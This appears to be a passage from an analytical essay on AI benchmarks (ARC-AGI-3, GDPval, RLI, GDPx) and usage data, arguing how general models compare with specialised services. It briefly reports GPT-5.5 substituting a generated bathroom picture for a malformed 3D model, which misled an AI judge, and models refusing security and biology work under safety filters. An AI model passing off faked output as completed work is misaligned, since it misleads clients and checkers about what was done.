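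AI systems did poorly on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for some time, and the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, the *Results* page of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed several models with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best had 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The competition limited how much computation an entry could use, so part of the rise from 24% comes from using more computation, but the models have plainly improved. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) still cites evidence that has largely disappeared when it treats the difficulty of these puzzles as a sign that neural networks can't reliably recombine what they know.

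ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier tests as measures of passive intelligence, because the puzzle supplies all the information. In a game, the player must try actions to learn what they do, work out what the goal might be, and plan how to reach it. A model receives each frame as text and replies with its next action.

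The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model needs, so it reflects how much experience the model needs to complete a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the release. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that finishes a level by trying everything gets much less credit than one that understands it quickly. Harder levels count for more than introductory ones.

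ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but this can't mean that each person solves every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one well below 100% is plausible because many people who finish a level need more actions than the median, and those who don't finish it presumably score zero on it.

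The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored far below that, at 0.50% by ARC Prize's revised figures. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### Memory and the harness

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can remember between steps. A language model starts each request with only the text the harness sends it, so what the harness keeps from earlier steps matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of actions.

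When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, which summarises old material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

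By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under both conditions. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
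|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected scores more than any amount of extra reasoning did. The best result on the Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise on the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, is still impressive.

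Which score is more informative depends on the purpose. The Standard harness probably understates how well Astra can learn, because playing a game without remembering your own reasoning is much like being Drexler's expert who can't form long-term memories. The harness is also unlike the products customers use. But a common harness is the fairer way to compare models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

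Astra compensated for the missing memory by writing very compact notes. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to two mechanisms. With a third harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. This is a small example of building new tools for an unfamiliar task, although the human players had no such help.

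With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. So after pre-training, it learned these games from less experience than a typical person. The score excludes pre-training, which Chollet's formula would include among the priors. The result shows that Astra can adapt to tasks like these with little new experience, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person who starts with the same knowledge.

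ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at the release that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, rules that always work the same way, and goals that a player can definitely reach.

### Talent for one kind of puzzle

Even so, critics can object that these tests measure a talent for abstract puzzles that may have little to do with learning a job. Scores on the three tests give this objection some support.

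| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
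| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Four of these models scored between 89% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2, yet their scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from under 8% to over 97%. Being good at working out rules from grids was evidently not enough to work them out by playing. The harness may explain part of the difference. ARC Prize does not say which harness was used for these figures, but the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its result with the Provider Adapter harness. The highest later scores probably come from that harness too and shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. The harness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since OpenAI's own settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to only 38.3%.

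Once developers know a test's format, they can also prepare for it by writing thousands of similar games and training models on them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this happened between March and September. A model trained this way would still face new rules in each hidden game, but it would already have practice exploring small grid worlds. In Chollet's terms, its priors would be larger and the generalisation difficulty smaller than the test's designers intended.

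ARC Prize replies in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games remove everything except what any unfamiliar task requires. It calls them the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also requires. The reply seems right about failure, because a model that can't discover the goal of a simple game, even with its memory intact, will probably struggle with a new job that nobody explains. Success is weaker evidence, because real work also involves difficulties that the games leave out. For example, an agent running the insurer's mailroom might learn only months later that it sent a letter to the wrong department, and two managers might disagree about which department was right.

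Success in other games slightly supports ARC Prize's view. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data cutoff. Both games have far more complicated rules than ARC-AGI-3. But people have written a great deal about Pokémon and the first Slay the Spire, so neither game was entirely new to the model.

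Factor analysis could help settle whether the ARC-AGI-3 games measure an ability to learn that ordinary benchmarks miss or, as critics argue, only skill at puzzles. Researchers could take models with the same general capability index, use the same harness for every task, and check whether those with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores also learn unfamiliar work from fewer examples or only do better at other puzzles. The test would work best with mid-range models, because the leading ones now score too close to 100% on the games to tell apart.

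## What deployed systems show

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, but the many customers who use commercial models choose their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Records of this use are good evidence of how many kinds of work one model can be used for, but weaker evidence of what it can't do, because adoption also depends on price, trust and habit. The insurer might keep its mail away from a capable model because a lawyer worries about customers' privacy or the mailroom staff like their current system. Heavy use doesn't prove success either, since people also try things that fail.

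### Half of all jobs, very unevenly

Anthropic's Economic Index matches samples of conversations with its Claude models to a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) estimated that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been performed with Claude. A few models from one company were used across all of these jobs, whereas Drexler's picture of narrow services would have required a great many separate services to cover the same tasks.

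That estimate had barely changed in three months. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so new users were mostly bringing work somebody had already tried. One likely reason is that much of the work that had not yet appeared is physical.

Use of Claude is also concentrated. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on the consumer site, down from 24% in November, and 33% of traffic from businesses and developers who connect Claude to their own software. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of consumer conversations, though only about 4% of American workers hold such jobs.

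The 49% figure counts a task whether or not Claude did it well. In the January edition, Anthropic also weighted tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job, which changed which jobs appeared most exposed. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Its success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer. These success rates are uncertain because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

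AI use is uneven across tasks, even within one occupation. In a study of 207,049 sessions, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' use of Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

The software around a model affects these records too. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chat with Claude Code, a product that lets the model work on its own for long periods. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. People delegated more in Claude Code even when both products used the same class of model. A low level of delegation can therefore reflect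 the product rather than the model's ability.

Anthropic also asked about 9,700 users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the share of tasks Claude was recorded doing in their occupations. This suggests that records of use understate what AI can do, but the respondents were not typical workers: about 30% had computing jobs, and the survey left out people who rarely use Claude. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience gave answers about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work, perhaps because they know more about the parts of the job that aren't written down.

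### Office documents and engagement rings

Tests built from paid work remove some of these complications, because every model gets the same job and nobody has to decide whether to adopt it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from 44 knowledge-work occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field reports and some images. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one, or declare a tie.

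Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median work time of 11.5 hours. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version of a project as at least as good as the freelancer's.

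GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but on only 6.3% of RLI projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both tests compare AI work with paid human work, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how the judges score them.

GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI projects mostly require drawings, videos, music and 3D models. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the low RLI scores partly to AI's general weakness with images and other media, and partly to the length of the projects. The second explanation now looks doubtful, because when the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the freelancer had taken, success did not fall with length and if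 anything rose slightly. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Length may be a better guide to difficulty in coding, which could help explain why success falls with length in Anthropic's records.

The judging may also favour models on GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout sways the expert judges, because models did worse when the product was plain text. GDPval also supplies everything the job requires all at once. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observes that models did less well in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client really wants. OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out work that takes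 several drafts.

Two other tests put agents in messier working environments. APEX-Agents gives the agent a banking, consulting or legal task and a file system full of irrelevant documents and half-finished projects. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026, covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. In its finance tasks, agents must find what they need among thousands of files. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

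| Test | Work | Average human time | How judges score it | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare with a professional's work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | A language model checks a list of facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly design and media | 29 hours | Experts decide whether a client would accept it | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
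| GDPx | Long tasks in 11 fields | Not given | Share of tasks completed | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

These percentages don't measure the share of real work that AI can do. The APEX-Agents team revised the benchmark's tasks to make them harder for models. The GDPx tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if models appear to need more training. SemiAnalysis also believes that safety filters lowered the scores of some leading models, which refused parts of the security and biology work.

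Changes over time within one test are easier to interpret, although the conditions can change too. On RLI the best score rose from 2.5% (6 of 240 projects) at launch to 15.8% (38 projects) in less than a year. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project and little suitable software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 or more and a second agent to criticise their work. Even so, much of the rise probably comes from better models. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limit. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%) with similar software, though with three times the budget.

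A better model is not better at every service. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, it scored about 90 points higher. These are Elo points, a scale from chess. If the usual version of the scale applies, a model that leads by $d$ points should win a direct comparison with probability

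$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Judges would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time on the first test and 63% on the second. On the first test, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have stopped too early. A firm that switches to the newest general model still needs to check each of its services separately.

### Coding agents that design jewellery

RLI contains a small but clear case of general tools replacing custom ones. Its developers had built their own software to connect models to a computer, but have largely replaced it with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programmers. They added only the ability to see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, and the programming tools now attempt ring designs, animated advertisements and floor plans.

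These agents still depend on specialised programs. They use Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound, and earlier versions used separate AI models to make pictures, speech and video. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent which relies on a video model inherits that model's faults, such as badly rendered text. The arrangement resembles the combinations of models that Drexler expected in 2023.

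Running costs should also preserve specialisation, as Barnett conceded. The small text classifiers that beat prompted models on speed and cost support him, at least for firms with plenty of labelled data. Anthropic's records show a different response to running costs, with customers using Opus, the most expensive class of Claude model in the comparison, more often for higher-paid work. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task, the share of conversations that use Opus rises by 1.5 percentage points on the consumer site and by 2.8 points among customers who connect through their own software and pay for each token. On the consumer site, 34% of software developers' tasks used Opus, compared with 12% of tutors' tasks.

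These customers economise by choosing a smaller general model, so nobody has to build a separate model for tutoring. Small general models may take much of the market that Drexler expected narrow services to fill, because they are cheap to run and already cover most of the easy tasks. A specialised model then has to beat the small general model on cost, which is harder than beating the large one. It can still do so when the volume is very high, as with forty thousand letters a day.

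Developers also continue to release specialised variants of their general models. For example, Google released a Flash Cyber model for security work in September 2026. Safety filters may be a reason for such variants, along with cost and accuracy. When SemiAnalysis left out the three GDPx fields affected by safety filters, GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first. SemiAnalysis also attributed the lead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in biology to looser filters. A version for vetted customers could therefore provide a service that the ordinary version refuses, even if the two have nearly the same abilities.

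The same results partly support Barnett's prediction that few firms would supply the best base models. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) made the top five models on GDPx. DeepSeek's model scored 5.4% and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored 2.7%. Barnett also predicted that firms far behind the leader would lose their market, but test scores can't show whether that will happen.

### The work of checking the work

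A company that adopts a general model can often skip collecting training data. It still has to describe the task, connect the model to its systems and check the results, and checking seems to take a growing share of the effort.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a firm that has adopted AI about as thoroughly as any. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". Anthropic also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools.

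That last comparison rules out that Anthropic merely hired more productive people, though employees may also take up new tools when they have more to do. Anthropic is studying its own product, and its staff know that product unusually well, so other firms probably need more work to add each new use.

Checking also reduces the expected gain for the whole economy. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that Anthropic lowered one estimate of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth from 1.8% to between 1% and 1.2%. The article attributes the reduction to validation, error handling and rework.

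The GDPx results show how expensive checking can be when most attempts fail. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and completed 12% of them, so each completed task cost about $428 in model use. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16.29 per task and completed 10.9%, or about $149 per completed task. If a person paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt, checking adds about $500 per completed task for Opus, which needs 8.3 attempts per success, and $550 for Carbon, which needs 9.2. The totals are then roughly $930 and $700. Checking costs more than model use for both, and Carbon's price advantage shrinks from 65% to 25%.

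Automating the check doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and calibrated it on older models, but it estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was badly malformed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, which today's agents still do badly. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose a supplier, but not decide which work to send to a client.

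Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models had to gather the background themselves, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. A colleague had earlier tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but a manager still has to find what the models missed, about a third of the criteria, and supply it.

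Users do some of the adapting themselves. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and 4 points after also accounting for country, model and type of use. The longer-standing users may have learned how to get better results, although people who got poor results have probably left, which would also raise the group's success rate. If learning explains the difference, each new employee has to repeat it, and the supplier's pre-training has not removed that need.

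OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that freelance clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The larger budgets could mean that adapting AI to a new use still takes effort, but they are weak evidence of this because clients may also be attempting bigger projects that AI has made practical.

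### Why laboratories buy practice

AI laboratories pay other companies for *training environments*, simulated workplaces where a model practises a skill, such as using a spreadsheet, and a program scores its attempts. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is among those who see these purchases as evidence that models do not learn new jobs as easily as people do. A new employee can learn an unfamiliar program on the job. Patel and others argue that if models could learn this easily, laboratories would not need to buy environments for individual skills.

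Enough companies sell such practice that SemiAnalysis could recruit 14 suppliers of training data to write its test. The test's results fit Patel's argument fairly well. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, although all of them were trained on far more legal and financial text than any employee has read. Strict scoring may explain part of this, since an agent can get most of a legal task right and still fail it.

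Reinforcement learning across many environments may produce general skills, as pretraining on text did. GPT-3 learned some translation by predicting varied text, without separate training in it. Thousands of varied environments might likewise teach a model how to explore an unfamiliar program, check its work and recover from mistakes. The evidence from reinforcement learning supports a modest version of this, since gains often extend to other fields but mostly make existing abilities more reliable. The rise in RLI scores is harder to interpret. Evaluators keep 230 of the projects private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders don't know whether the laboratories bought training environments for design and animation.

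The best evidence would come from training copies of a model on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments, none of them in law, and then measuring how much practice each copy needs to reach a set level at legal work. If the practice needed falls steadily as the number of environments grows, the added environments are building a general ability to learn; if it stays the same, they are adding one skill at a time. Artificial Analysis has announced a test of how well language models learn from practice when controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

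Patel's argument also has a gap unrelated to generalisation. A laboratory can have good reason to buy a training environment even if its model could learn the skill on the job. If a million customers each spent ten minutes teaching a model to use a common accounting program, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total. Training the model once would save that time, much as employers pay for courses on subjects that their staff could work out alone.

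This explains purchases for skills that many customers share, such as using spreadsheets and browsers, but it doesn't help with work that only one firm does. No start-up will build an environment for the insurer's K7 letters, because it would have only one customer. The model has to learn that work from what the insurer can give it. Sales of training environments are no evidence that it can do so.
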